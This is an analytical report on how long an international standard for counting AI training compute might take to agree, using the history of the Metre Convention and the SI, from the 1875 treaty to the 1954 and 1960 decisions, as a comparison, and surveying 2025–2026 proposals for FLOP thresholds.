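# The Metre Convention and the SI as a guide to how long an international standard for AI training compute would take

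## What the Metre Convention is, and what a compute standard would be

The Metre Convention is the treaty behind international agreement on units of measurement. Representatives of seventeen nations signed it in Paris on 20 May 1875. The treaty founded the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM, from its French name), with headquarters at Sèvres, near Paris, and gave member governments a permanent way to act together on units, according to the BIPM's *Founding documents and explanatory texts*. Two bodies oversee the Bureau: the General Conference (CGPM), where member governments make the binding decisions, and the International Committee (CIPM), whose measurement scientists prepare those decisions. The CGPM adopted the first six base units of the International System of Units (SI), including the metre and the kilogram, in 1954 and named the system in 1960. The SI now has seven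 base units, and other units, such as the metre per second, come from multiplying and dividing them.

Governments have begun to write laws that refer to the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. No treaty specifies how to count these operations. People who want such a treaty often cite the metre as a precedent, and judging how good a precedent it is requires a few terms from the science of measurement.

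### Six terms, with the metre as the example

A **unit** is an amount that people have agreed on to express other amounts of the same kind as numbers. ISO's *Quantities and units* describes a unit as "defined and adopted by convention". The metre, for example, is the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second, and a table two metres long is twice that distance.

Measuring with a defined unit also requires a **reference standard**, a physical object or set-up that puts the unit's definition into practice and against which a laboratory checks its other instruments. For the metre, this was once a metal bar, and today laboratories use lasers held at a steady frequency. According to the entry on *measurement standard* in the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) vocabulary for the field, such a reference must have a stated value and a stated uncertainty.

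A **measuring procedure** is the set of written instructions for a measurement, such as how to support the rod, what temperature to keep it at, how many readings to take and how to process them. JCGM counts the calculation as part of the procedure, which will matter a good deal for AI because most of the measuring there is calculation.

**Traceability** is an unbroken, documented chain of comparisons from an everyday instrument back to an agreed reference. NIST, the American national measurement institute, describes a typical chain. An instrument company sends its best reference to NIST, which calibrates it and returns it with a report. The company uses that reference to check a working standard, and the working standard to calibrate the instruments it sells. Customers can then trace their instruments to the SI through these records without dealing with NIST themselves.

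**Measurement uncertainty** is the spread of values that the true one might reasonably have, given what the measurer knows. In one of JCGM's examples, a one-kilogram standard has an uncertainty of three micrograms, or three parts in a billion. Every link in a chain of calibrations adds some uncertainty, so the tape measure at the bottom is always less certain than the laser at the top. JCGM also warns, in its entry on *metrological traceability*, that a result with a complete chain of calibrations may still be too uncertain for its purpose, or mistaken.

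*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines a **threshold** as a simple decision rule under which whoever exceeds a fixed value of some quantity comes under closer scrutiny.

A speed limit needs all six. For example, one type of roadside device times a car between two detection points. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) writes model regulations for such devices, which its member states can adopt. Its *Traffic speed meters* (2025) specifies the kilometre per hour as the unit and allows an error of at most 0.5% in the distance between the detection points, so the speed measurement depends on the metre. Before a type of automatic meter is approved, a laboratory normally compares it with a reference meter on at least 500 passing vehicles. At speeds up to 100 km/h, the reference must be accurate to within 0.6 km/h, and the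 meter under test may be off by up to 3 km/h. A driver doing exactly 50 km/h in a 50 km/h zone could therefore get a reading of 53.

All of that is work for engineers. How much error to allow is also a judgement, but one that a technical committee can make. The limit of 50 is a choice between safety and speed that measurement can't settle. Two countries can disagree about the right limit for a village street and still trust each other's speed cameras. OIML expressly leaves "the policy of setting speed limits" out of its rules.

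### Training compute

An AI model of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very large set of numbers. To train it, a developer repeatedly runs example data through it and adjusts the numbers to improve its output. Specialised chips do this through multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total number of these operations. Each one is usually called a FLOP, short for floating-point operation. Floating-point is the way the chip stores a number, as a string of digits and an exponent.

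Training compute totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten. The figure 10^26 is a one followed by 26 zeros. Each step up in the exponent is a factor of ten, so a legal limit of 10^26 is ten times as high as a limit of 10^25, even though the two look similar. The SI also has prefixes for numbers of this size. In SI terms, 10^26 FLOP is a hundred yottaFLOP, though the power of ten is easier to read. In 2022 the CGPM added prefixes for 10^27 and 10^30, partly because data science would soon need them.

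The laws refer to the total number of operations, measured in FLOP. This is often confused with a chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second, because chip makers advertise speed and the abbreviations for the two are nearly identical. FLOP per second corresponds to the speedometer in a car and FLOP to the odometer. A single chip running at 10^15 FLOP per second would need more than 3,000 years to perform 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would perform the same total in 116 days.

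Regulators settled on training compute in large part because of timing. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate it before training starts, since the developer has to budget for the chips. Test results exist only once there is a model to test, and the effects on society show only after release. If a rule is to impose duties during development, the developer has to know in advance that it applies, and few other quantities allow that. Bommasani and colleagues add that fairly authoritative methods exist for measuring compute, and that outsiders who run or monitor the data centres might be able to check it.

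Models trained with more compute have also, on the whole, been able to do more. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, accepts compute as "a useful proxy for capabilities until alternatives are matured" in its issue brief *Measuring Training Compute*, but prefers thresholds based on the capabilities themselves. Bommasani and colleagues thought compute a limited guide to risk, partly because it leaves out how widely people use a model, and advised governments to treat it at most as an easy first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look. So even its defenders value it mainly because it is available early. A regulator asks about FLOP to help judge a model's capabilities or risks, whereas a merchant buying cloth by the metre cares about the length itself.

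### Three things that go by the name of "compute standard"

French has two words for "standard". A *norme* is a written specification, and an *étalon* is a reference to measure against, such as the metre bar. The JCGM's vocabulary covers only the *étalon*. The term "compute standard" is looser still and can mean an agreed unit, counting rule or threshold.

The unit is the easy part of a compute standard. For length, people had to choose an arbitrary amount, build an object to embody it and send copies around the world. A number of operations is a count, like the number of turns in a coil. ISO gives the unit for counts as the number one, which is the same in every country and needs no metal prototype or stabilised laser.

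A count does need a statement of what to count. According to slides on counting published by BIPM, with only one unit available, "we rely on a clear description of the quantity being described". For training compute, that description is the counting rule, and reasonable people could write it in several ways. For example, developers often train several versions of a model and discard most of them, so the rule has to specify whether operations used on the discarded versions count. The Frontier Model Forum recommends leaving them out, on the ground that they contribute nothing directly to the finished model. If a company uses 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP on a project, a quarter of it on versions it abandons, its model took 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP under the Forum's rule and 1.2 × 10^26 under a rule that counts everything. A law with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would cover the model only under the second rule, even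 if everyone agreed on which operations the company had run.

An agreed threshold would be more to ask for. The European Union's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP, and a United States executive order, since rescinded, used 10^26. The EU and the United States used the same unit and disagreed only about how many models a government should watch, which is the same sort of disagreement as the one about village streets.

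The Metre Convention is a precedent for agreeing on how to measure. For compute, that would mostly mean agreeing on a counting rule and a way to check that companies have followed it. The Convention is hardly a precedent for a common threshold, because its signatories agreed to share a unit without agreeing to any limits on what they measured with it. A treaty that forbids training above some number of FLOP would be closer to a worldwide speed limit, and the history of the metre is no guide to how long that would take.

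Some people would rather have governments agree on capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. Many of these tests seem to measure what ISO calls an ordinal quantity, which a set procedure can rank but which has no unit. ISO's examples include the hardness of metals on the Rockwell scale and the octane number of petrol. Similarly, a model that passes 80% of a test is better at that test than one that passes 40%, but it isn't twice as capable in a sense that carries over to other tests. An agreed evaluation would therefore have to fix the whole procedure, including the questions, because the quantity is defined only by that procedure.

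### Four stages of acceptance

"Accepted" can also refer to any of four stages, and an estimate of how long acceptance takes is useful only if the reader knows which stage it covers.

Experts agree on a definition. For the SI, the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) did this. In 1956, having received replies from twenty-one countries to an official enquiry, it recommended a name for the system and a list of its units.

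Governments adopt the definition jointly. They did so for the SI in 1960, when the CGPM approved the Committee's recommendation.

National laws make SI units compulsory, so a decision in Paris changes a country's road signs only if that country changes its own rules. OIML's regulation on speed meters calls for SI units "unless a country's legal units are different", as they are in Britain, where speed limits are in miles per hour.

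The people who make measurements use the standard. American workshops, such as the instrument company that sends its reference to NIST, can be thoroughly tied to the SI even though the country marks its roads in miles and never made its drivers learn metric units. The stages don't have to come in order, and a standard can stay at one of them for a very long time.

This report asks how long a compute standard, above all a counting rule, would take to reach each of these stages. Seventeen states signed the Metre Convention in 1875, and the SI got its base units 79 years later and its name 85 years later. Any estimate for AI based on this history, whether eighty years or far fewer because everything moves faster now, is only as good as the conditions the two cases share. Those have to be compared one at a time: who wanted the standard and why, how hard the thing was to define, whether anyone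 could check the results, what institution looked after it, and what national law did with it. One more condition is specific to compute. Training compute is useful to a regulator only while it remains a fair guide to what a model can do, which may be for less time than a treaty takes to negotiate. The committees that worked on the metre could be slow because length was as useful to a cloth merchant in 1960 as it had been in 1875.

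## What happened between 1875 and 1954

The Metre Convention of 1875 at first covered only length and mass. The project to create one practical system of units for all the member countries began in 1948, and the General Conference (CGPM) adopted the SI's base units six years later, in 1954. The claim that a measurement standard took eighty years to win acceptance includes the 73 years before that project began.

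Six years understates the time it took, though, because physicists and electrical engineers had by then spent about half a century on electricity, the hardest part. A fair figure depends on how much of that earlier work one counts.

### The decisions of 1948 to 1971

By 1948 the International Union of Physics had asked the International Committee (CIPM) to adopt a practical system of units for international use, and the French government had sent the CGPM a similar request with a draft attached. In response, the CGPM (1948) instructed the CIPM to hold an "energetic, active, official enquiry" among scientific, technical and educational circles in all countries, using the French draft as a basis. The CIPM was then to recommend a single practical system "suitable for adoption by all countries adhering to the Metre Convention".

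In its request, the physicists' union recommended the metre, the kilogram, the second and one electrical unit, but it did not recommend that physicists give up the older system they worked in, which used the centimetre and the gram. That must have made agreement easier, because physicists could support a common system for practical work without changing anything in their own laboratories.

The CIPM had received 21 replies by 1956. The Convention had 32 member states in 1950, so even if every reply came from a member, about a third of the members had not replied.

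The decision people usually cite came in October 1954, when the CGPM adopted the metre for length, the kilogram for mass, the second for time, the ampere for electric current, the degree Kelvin for temperature and the candela for luminous intensity (roughly, how bright a lamp is in a given direction). The resolution names these six units without defining them. The second, the unit of time, had no official definition at all. *The Système International D'Unités (SI) of 1960* (Giunta, 2023) cites Terry Quinn, a former director of the International Bureau (BIPM), as saying that until 1956 people simply took it to be 1/86,400 of a day. So in 1954 governments agreed on which units to build a system from, while the definitions were settled separately.

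The 1960 resolution, which gave the system its name, was much longer. It set the abbreviation SI, prefixes from pico (a trillionth) to tera (a trillion) and, by Giunta's count, 27 units formed by combining the base units. The CGPM also left the list open to later additions. In 1971 it added a seventh base unit, the mole, to measure amounts of substance in chemistry. If acceptance means the completion of the system, it came in 1971, and the eighty-year figure is too short.

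The CGPM met in 1948, 1954 and 1960, and both six-year gaps, from instruction to base units and from base units to name, match those dates. The CIPM had a name ready in 1956 but waited four years for the CGPM to approve it. It's hard to say how much faster the work would have gone with annual meetings, but the gaps reflect the CGPM's timetable at least as much as the difficulty of the questions.

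### Electricity, the part that took longest

According to NIST's *Historical context of the SI*, after 1875 the CIPM concentrated on making new metal prototypes of the metre and the kilogram, which the first CGPM approved in 1889. The treaty did not cover electrical units until governments amended it in 1921. In the meantime, other people developed several incompatible ways of measuring electricity.

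In 1861 two engineers from the Atlantic cable project told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that telegraphy now needed universally accepted electrical standards. The Association's physicists wanted to derive electrical units from mechanical ones, and in 1874 the Association introduced the CGS system, which builds its units from the centimetre, the gram and the second.

Physicists can define electrical units in such a system from either the force between two charges at rest or the force between two wires carrying currents. As Giunta sets out, current has the dimensions L^(3/2) M^(1/2) T^(−2) on the first approach and L^(1/2) M^(1/2) T^(−1) on the second, where L is length, M is mass and T is time. Dividing the first by the second gives L/T, a speed, which turns out to be the speed of light. Two physicists could therefore correctly measure the same current and report numbers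 that differed by a factor of about thirty billion.

Neither approach gave units of a convenient size for a telegraph office, so engineers used a third set, the practical units, in which a volt was 10^8 of the second kind of CGS unit and an ohm was 10^9. An international congress of electricians endorsed these units in Paris in 1881, without help from the Metre Convention. From then on, engineers had units they could use and physicists had a system that was consistent in theory, but they needed powers of ten to convert between the two.

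The Italian physicist Giovanni Giorgi found a solution in 1901. The engineers' unit of energy, the joule, was 10^7 CGS units. Replacing the gram and the centimetre with the kilogram and the metre makes the unit of energy larger by exactly the same factor, because a kilogram is 10^3 grams and a square metre is 10^4 square centimetres. The joule and the watt were therefore already the natural units of energy and power in a system based on the metre, the kilogram and the second. Giorgi proposed adding one electrical unit as a fourth base unit. The engineers' other units would then fit in without any powers of ten, and a volt times an ampere would be a watt.

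Engineers could keep all their units under this proposal, but physicists had to accept a fourth base unit and rewrite the equations of electromagnetism. Kennelly (1935) describes the proposal as gradually winning over physicists and engineers until official committees took it up in the 1930s. In 1933 the CGPM chose a policy that in effect favoured the CGS system. In 1935 the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the electrical industry's standards body, endorsed the metre, kilogram and second but left the choice of the fourth unit open, so the two organisations were at odds for a while.

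The CIPM's own committee on electricity recommended the metre, kilogram, second and ampere in 1939, and the CIPM approved the recommendation in 1946, two years before the CGPM ordered its enquiry. Four of the six base units of 1954 therefore had the CIPM's approval before the enquiry began. This is the main reason not to treat the six years from 1948 to 1954 as the time needed to agree on a system of units from scratch.

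### What the wars cost

The CGPM first met in 1889 and then every six years until 1913. The First World War delayed the next meeting by two years, to 1921. After 1933 the CGPM did not meet again until 1948, nine years late.

Individual projects were delayed by similar amounts. In 1913 the CGPM endorsed a plan for an absolute temperature scale and asked the heads of the national laboratories to work on it together. The First World War began before they had made much progress, and the CGPM did not adopt an extended temperature scale until 1927.

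The Second World War delayed a change in the electrical units. The official "international" units had relied on physical reference standards since 1893, and were due to be replaced on 1 January 1940 by "absolute" units, which are derived from mechanical units. In April 1940, Crittenden of the American National Bureau of Standards reported in *Revision of electrical units* (1940) that the international situation had postponed the change indefinitely. It took effect on 1 January 1948, eight years late. By then the CIPM had moved the absolute units from the CGS system to Giorgi's, according to the Hungarian history journal *Technikatörténeti szemle* (1978).

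The wait probably harmed few people. *Electrical and photometric units changed* (1947), a notice in an engineering journal, reported that the new values would noticeably affect only high-precision measurements. The Bureau of Standards gave both old and new values in the certificates it issued during 1947, so its customers had a year to prepare.

The wars account for only about eleven of the 53 years between Giorgi's proposal and the decision of 1954. Giorgi had been making his case for 13 years before the First World War started, and the IEC did not endorse even three of his four base units until 1935. Most of the time seems to have been spent persuading people who already had units that worked for them, and waiting for the next conference.

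### Dividing up the 79 years

International interest in a common metric system began at the great exhibitions in London and Paris in 1851, 1855 and 1867, where scientists and politicians started to see its advantages, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *SI*. The table starts with these exhibitions.

| Interval | Dates | Years | Share of the 79 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| First calls to treaty | 1851–1875 | 24 | none (earlier) |
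| Treaty to prototypes | 1875–1889 | 14 | 18% (part of the next row) |
| Treaty to wider scope | 1875–1921 | 46 | 58% |
| Wider scope to instruction | 1921–1948 | 27 | 34% |
| Instruction to base units | 1948–1954 | 6 | 8% |
| Base units to name | 1954–1960 | 6 | none (later) |

For 73 of the 79 years (92%), no one had instructed the CIPM to prepare a general system of units. The treaty did not cover electricity for the first 46 of those years, so they should not count as time spent agreeing on the SI. The 27 years after 1921 are harder to classify. They include the choice of the ampere, without which the SI would not exist in its present form, but also the nine years by which the Second World War delayed the conference. Adding all 27 to the six years after the CIPM was instructed gives 33 years of work on the SI inside the treaty organisation, or 24 without the wartime delay.

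One could also date the start from the idea rather than the organisation. Giorgi made the proposal that became the core of the system in 1901, which gives 53 years. At least three figures could therefore defensibly replace "eighty years": six years from the formal instruction, 24 to 33 from when the treaty organisation could work on electricity, and 53 from Giorgi's proposal. The 53 years are probably the best guide to how long specialists can disagree when each camp already has a method that suits it. The six years are a better guide to how fast an existing organisation can move once the main dispute is over.

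None of these figures transfers directly to AI, because the SI covers many quantities and training compute is only one. The metre alone is a closer comparison. The treaty came 8 years after the exhibition of 1867, where a committee called for countries to adopt the metric system, and the prototypes came 22 years after it. Counting from 1851 gives 24 and 38 years. Those campaigners had a large advantage because the unit they were asking other countries to adopt already existed. France had deposited its platinum standards of the metre and the kilogram in its national archives in 1799. One could reasonably count from then and get about eighty years for the metre, since the treaty came 76 years later, but much of that time passed before anyone campaigned for an international standard.

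As of 2026, governments have no treaty organisation with a mandate to write a rule for counting training compute, so the equivalent of the process that ran from 1948 to 1954 has not started. Whether specialists disagree as much as the physicists and engineers of 1901 did depends on how hard training compute is to define.

### Membership, and what "universal" can mean

The number of countries that have joined the Convention is another measure of acceptance. BIPM's *Member States and Associates* gives the figures for 1999 and 2023, and BIPM's *Associates* gives the latest.

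| Year | Member states | Average net gain per decade since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 1875 | 17 | – |
| 1900 | 21 | 1.6 |
| 1950 | 32 | 2.2 |
| 1999 | 48 | 3.3 |
| 2023 | 64 | 6.7 |
| 2026 | 69 | (five new members, all in 2026) |

Membership grew most slowly in the first 25 years and fastest after 1999. Some of the later growth must be due to there being more countries that could join. The BIPM links the rise since 1999 to an arrangement made that year, under which national laboratories recognise one another's measurement standards and calibration certificates. The arrangement gave governments a commercial reason to take part. In the same year the CGPM created a cheaper status, Associate, for countries that wanted to use the arrangement without joining the treaty.

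The five states that joined the Convention in 2026 were Uzbekistan, Albania, the Dominican Republic, Peru and Azerbaijan. Peru had signed in 1875 and left in 1956, and it rejoined on 11 August 2026. It had been an Associate since 2009, and BIPM (2026) reports that in that time its national institute took part in 111 international comparisons of measurements and registered 1,492 calibration services in the BIPM's database. Peruvian laboratories were thus closely involved in the world measurement system while Peru was outside the treaty. The Dominican Republic also rejoined, having been a member from 1954 to 2015. Venezuela, which also signed in 1875, has left twice and is still not a member.

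A country may join the Convention long after it adopts metric units, or long before. The Netherlands adopted the metric system in 1817 and joined the Convention 112 years later, in 1929. The United States signed in 1875 and still marks its roads in miles. The number of members therefore doesn't show how many people measure in metres, and the number of signatures on a compute treaty would be an equally poor guide to how many developers followed its counting rule.

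The Convention is far from universal, if "universal" means that every country has joined. It had roughly thirty members in 1948, when the CGPM asked for a system suited to all of them. Now, after 151 years, its 69 members make up 36% of the 193 members of the United Nations. In September 2023, 85 UN members took no part in the BIPM's work, even as Associates. The same method gives 82 today, if the Caribbean Community, which participates as a single Associate, still represents eleven states. The CGPM made "universality" an official aim in 2022, and in October 2026 it invited more states to take part as observers.

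For trade, however, the mutual recognition arrangement is close to universal. In an update for the World Trade Organization, BIPM (2026) puts the countries in it at about 98% of world GDP and 85% of world population. An agreement on training compute could come similarly close with far fewer signatories, as long as they included the countries where developers train the largest models. It would also fail more easily, because the absence of one of those countries could matter more than the absence of all 82 does for the metre.

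## Why governments agreed in 1875, and who wants a compute standard now

Geodesists, scientists who measure the size and shape of the Earth, pushed hardest for the Metre Convention. By the 1860s surveyors in several European countries had covered their own territory with networks of triangles, and geodesists wanted to join these networks across borders. Each network started from a baseline, typically a few kilometres long, which surveyors measured on the ground with rods. They calculated all the other distances from the baseline and the angles of the triangles, so an error of one part in a hundred thousand in the rod's length made every distance on the map wrong by the same proportion.

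Most European surveyors still worked from copies of the Toise of Peru, a French standard of 1735 a little under two metres long, while Spain's used the metre. The official ratio between the two units was slightly off. The International Bureau (BIPM) later measured the toise that had belonged to the Prussian astronomer Friedrich Bessel and found it 26 micrometres longer than the ratio implied, or about 13 parts in a million. On a line 100 kilometres long, perfect measurements in toises and in metres would have differed by about 1.3 metres after conversion.

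In 1867 a geodesy conference in Berlin recommended that everyone adopt the metre. It also asked for a new European prototype of the metre and an international bureau to look after it. The old prototype was a platinum bar in the French national archives. Inspectors in the 1860s found wear on its end faces, which was serious because the distance between those faces defined the metre. The bar also tended to bend slightly in use.

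Trade was a motive too, though probably a weaker one. People who met at the Paris exhibition of 1855 founded an association for uniform decimal measures, weights and currencies, and its campaign led to the committee that called for the metric system at the exhibition of 1867. But the proceedings of the Conférence du Mètre, the diplomatic conference that produced the treaty in 1875, record an argument over whether merchants needed a more exact metre. The Dutch delegate, the physicist Johannes Bosscha, thought they didn't. Wilhelm Foerster, who ran the German weights and measures office, replied that countries had always adopted the metric system because of the needs of science, since merchants were attached to their old customs and could do without precision. The Swiss delegate, Adolphe Hirsch, gave an example from industry. Builders in Russia had been unable to use the iron cables made for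 a long bridge, because the engineers who worked out where the piers should stand had used a slightly different rule from those who worked on the cables.

Foerster and Hirsch both directed observatories, so they may have tended to overrate precision. Still, the campaign's core members could not finish their own work without a common standard.

### The war and the conference

In 1869 members of the Academy of Sciences in St Petersburg proposed joint action to their colleagues in Paris. The French government then invited other countries to join a commission that would build the new metre. The Franco-Prussian War broke out in July 1870, two weeks before the commission was due to meet. The delegates who could travel met anyway, without the Germans, and agreed to reconvene when everyone could attend. France lost the war, and the republic that replaced the emperor sent the invitations again. Scientists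 from about thirty countries met in Paris in September 1872.

The newly unified Germany had adopted the metric system, so its legal unit of length now depended on a bar held by France, which it had just defeated in the Franco-Prussian War.

The commission of 1872 settled most of the technical questions. It decided to copy the old bar as closely as possible, gave the work to its French members and appointed a permanent committee of twelve to compare the copies. It also said that an international bureau would be very useful and asked France to propose a treaty to create one. A year later the committee had no premises or instruments for its comparisons. It thought it wrong for France to pay for everything and asked for a diplomatic conference. Germany and Russia had not recognised the committee, which probably made its work harder.

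The conference opened on 1 March 1875, and twenty states eventually took part. None of them contested the metre. Building the new standards caused no difficulty, but the bureau led to long deliberations, according to the Belgian government's memorandum to its parliament, printed in the Chambre des Représentants' *Convention conclue, le 20 mai 1875, entre la Belgique et différents pays*. The diplomats referred the question of the bureau to their scientific advisers, who met seven times in four weeks and produced two rival drafts.

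Germany, Switzerland, Spain and others supported a draft under which a permanent scientific institute in Paris would keep the prototypes, regularly compare national copies with them and check precision instruments for anyone who asked. Bosscha presented the other draft, which provided for little more than a guarded store. Three diplomats would each hold a different key to it, the duty would rotate among the embassies every three years, and a commission would meet at long intervals to see whether the bars had changed.

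Hirsch argued that metal might alter with age, so somebody had to keep checking the standards. Foerster added that people who rarely use an instrument use it badly. His example was a kilogram long used as a standard in Prussia. Alexander von Humboldt and François Arago, two of the most famous scientists of the century, had got it wrong by 12 milligrams. General Arthur Morin, who represented Portugal as well as France, was unconvinced. He said that a platinum rule from the 1790s had kept the same coefficient of expansion for eighty years, and that his own institution, the Conservatoire des arts et métiers, had received only fifteen requests for copies of the standards in 27 years. He expected the institute to attract second-rate assistants and its supervisors to become an oligarchy. Bosscha feared a scientific authority that would hinder free research.

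Morin had an interest in the outcome, since a permanent bureau would take over work that the Conservatoire did. The drafts also differed less in practice than one would think from the speeches. General Carlos Ibáñez of Spain pointed out that, once the new prototypes had been distributed, the drafts would differ by only one employee, since one called for a director and an assistant and the other for just a director.

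Germany wanted an institution that France didn't control. Foerster had instructions that Germany would continue in the project only if it included a neutral international bureau. Germany would accept Paris as the bureau's seat if France guaranteed its neutrality and independence. A French official, Charles Jagerschmidt, tried to satisfy everyone by proposing two treaties, one to finish the prototypes and another for the states that wanted a permanent bureau. Hirsch objected that nobody would then know who owned the prototypes.

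France had stayed neutral until 23 March, when it came out in favour of the permanent bureau, and that seems to have decided the matter. Sweden and Norway had said from the start that their answer would depend on how many important states took part, and their delegates now expected to join. The bureau's supporters also gave up their first draft's rule of one vote per million inhabitants. The treaty gives each state one vote, which must have reassured the smaller countries.

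Nine delegates signed the draft for a permanent bureau on 1 April. By 20 May, when the conference ended, seventeen states had signed the treaty, including several whose delegates had preferred a guarded store to a bureau. The signatories were Argentina, Austria-Hungary, Belgium, Brazil, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, the Ottoman Empire, Peru, Portugal, Russia, Spain, Sweden and Norway (counted as one state), Switzerland, the United States and Venezuela.

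Britain, the Netherlands and Greece did not sign. The British mostly didn't use the metric system, but the Dutch had used it since 1817, so attachment to other units doesn't explain the refusals. Bosscha, the Dutch delegate, told the others that his government had joined the project to help make prototypes and had never expected it to lead to a permanent establishment. The Greek delegate had instructions to leave the prototypes with France. The British delegate, Henry Chisholm, had personally voted for a bureau in 1872 and persuaded his government to reconsider, but it still refused.

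In 1877 the new International Committee (CIPM) rejected the bars that the French section had made from its large casting of 1874, because the alloy contained iron and ruthenium. The rejection helped those who wanted an independent body.

### What the signatories took on

Signing committed a government to very little. It had to help pay for the Bureau, whose premises and equipment could cost no more than 400,000 francs, with a running budget of 75,000 francs a year at first and 50,000 later. According to the Chambre des Représentants document, Belgium's share was about 8,000 francs to set up the Bureau, then 1,500 francs a year, falling to 1,000. That final annual payment was a fifteenth of the 15,000 francs the Bureau's director was to earn.

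The treaty did not require anyone to use the metre. Contributions depended on population, multiplied by three where the metric system was compulsory, by two where it was optional and by one everywhere else. A country that kept its own units could therefore pay as little as a third of what a country of the same size paid if its metric system was compulsory. Under the *Convention—Weights and Measures*, the text the United States government published with an English translation, any state could join later, and any member could leave after twelve years if it gave a year's notice and gave up its share in the prototypes.

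Even so, ratification could be slow. The treaty set a target of six months, but the American Senate did not consent until May 1878, three years after the signing.

### How Britain came to join

Britain joined in September 1884. It had metre bars that needed calibrating, and the Bureau declined to do the work for a country outside the treaty.

The treaty apparently did not force the Bureau to turn Britain away. Under article 6 of the *Convention—Weights and Measures*, the Bureau could compare standards at the request of governments, scientific societies or even individual instrument makers. The regulations attached to the treaty provided for states outside it to pay a fee for such comparisons. A transitional clause also entitled every country represented in 1872 to the prototypes it had ordered, whether or not it signed. More likely, the people who ran the Bureau chose to treat calibration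 as a benefit of membership, at least for a large country that had declined to share the costs.

Calibration was a good benefit to withhold from non-members. The Bureau kept the prototypes, so any other laboratory could only compare a bar with a copy. Each new member also made a calibration more valuable, because it tied the bar to one more country's standards. Joining was cheap by comparison, and Britain could keep its yards and pounds. The treaty even required the Bureau to compare the new prototypes with non-metric standards. The British government had refused to take part in any permanent bureau, but nine years later Britain was helping to pay for one.

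### Who is asking for a compute standard

The most detailed international plans for AI come from researchers and campaigners who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Four of them, all from 2025, specify thresholds: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre).

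| Proposal | Ban above (total FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (total FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | – |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | – | – |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 |

The lowest and highest proposed bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Al Ramiah and colleagues would forbid training above 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the European Union's AI Act only imposes duties. Scher and colleagues would forbid it above 10^24 FLOP. They would also ban more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model, and would monitor any group of chips equivalent to 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. A hundred of those fit in a 12-metre container, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

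*A Narrow Path* and Aguirre's proposal set the same two totals but different speed limits. A data centre running at Aguirre's limit would reach 10^27 FLOP in about 116 days, while one running at the limit in *A Narrow Path* would take more than three years. A speed limit gives inspectors time to notice a forbidden training run, and the limit in *A Narrow Path* would give them ten times as long as Aguirre's.

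Four of the eight proposals give no threshold. They are mainly about how to check compliance and leave others to set the number, so the omission doesn't suggest doubt about whether a threshold is useful. Koopmanschap and Barten chose proposals with detailed enforcement measures and excluded those that deal mainly with institutions, so their sample probably leans towards strict regimes.

All four bans could use the same counting rule, so governments could probably agree on the rule sooner than on the threshold. But the campaigners want the rule because they want the limit, and a government that opposes the limit has a reason to delay the rule.

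The geodesists wanted to measure their own baselines better, and nobody gained from a baseline that came out short. By contrast, most of the people who want training compute measured are outside the companies that would have to supply the measurement, and a company near a threshold gains from a low count.

Some developers and regulators have a problem similar to the geodesists'. A developer that sells in several countries may have to report the same training run under different laws, and would like to calculate only one figure. The Frontier Model Forum's brief on measuring compute is partly a response to that need. Regulators who want to compare reports from different companies also need consistent figures. But a technical document that regulators happen to copy might satisfy both groups, so they have less reason than the geodesists had to press for a treaty.

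### The diplomacy of late 2026

Governments have started to negotiate about AI, though so far mostly about matters other than units. In the United States, six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters (December 2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These deadlines implement a voluntary accord that the White House announced in September.

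In the same month, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026). In November, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, but the United States and China did not. The call included promises of outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but no common risk limits, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (The Next Web, November 2026). Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (*UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, Al Jazeera, November 2026).

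The reported commitments are about controlling models, testing them and warning others when something goes wrong. Any of these efforts could include a rule for counting training compute. The American minimum standards have the nearest deadline, and auditors will need an agreed way to establish what a company has trained. The US-China dialogue would matter more for an international rule, because it brings together the two governments whose agreement such a rule most needs.

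The conference of 1875 took only eleven weeks, but scientists had already been at work for eight years. They had chosen the unit and the alloy and had started to cast the bars, so the diplomats had only the bureau left to argue about. Guterres's one-year timetable for a framework would have to include most of the technical work as well, unless the framework left the measurements for later.

### How far the comparison holds

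Agreeing on the metre was easier because it didn't require governments to disclose anything sensitive. Maps were military assets in the 1870s, but Germany could have its metre bar calibrated in Paris without showing anyone a map. A rival could, however, use a training compute figure to estimate how much a company or country has been able to invest in a model and how large the model might be. Governments that regard AI as a strategic contest will be reluctant to disclose that information.

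Two things weaken this objection. First, outsiders already know a good deal about who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. These estimates don't show what each company trained, but they limit how much more a compute figure could reveal. Second, a counting rule contains no secrets. Two governments could agree on how to count without telling each other any results, much as Germany and France shared a metre without sharing surveys. Secrecy becomes a problem when someone has to report a number, so it should delay the later stages of acceptance more than the first two.

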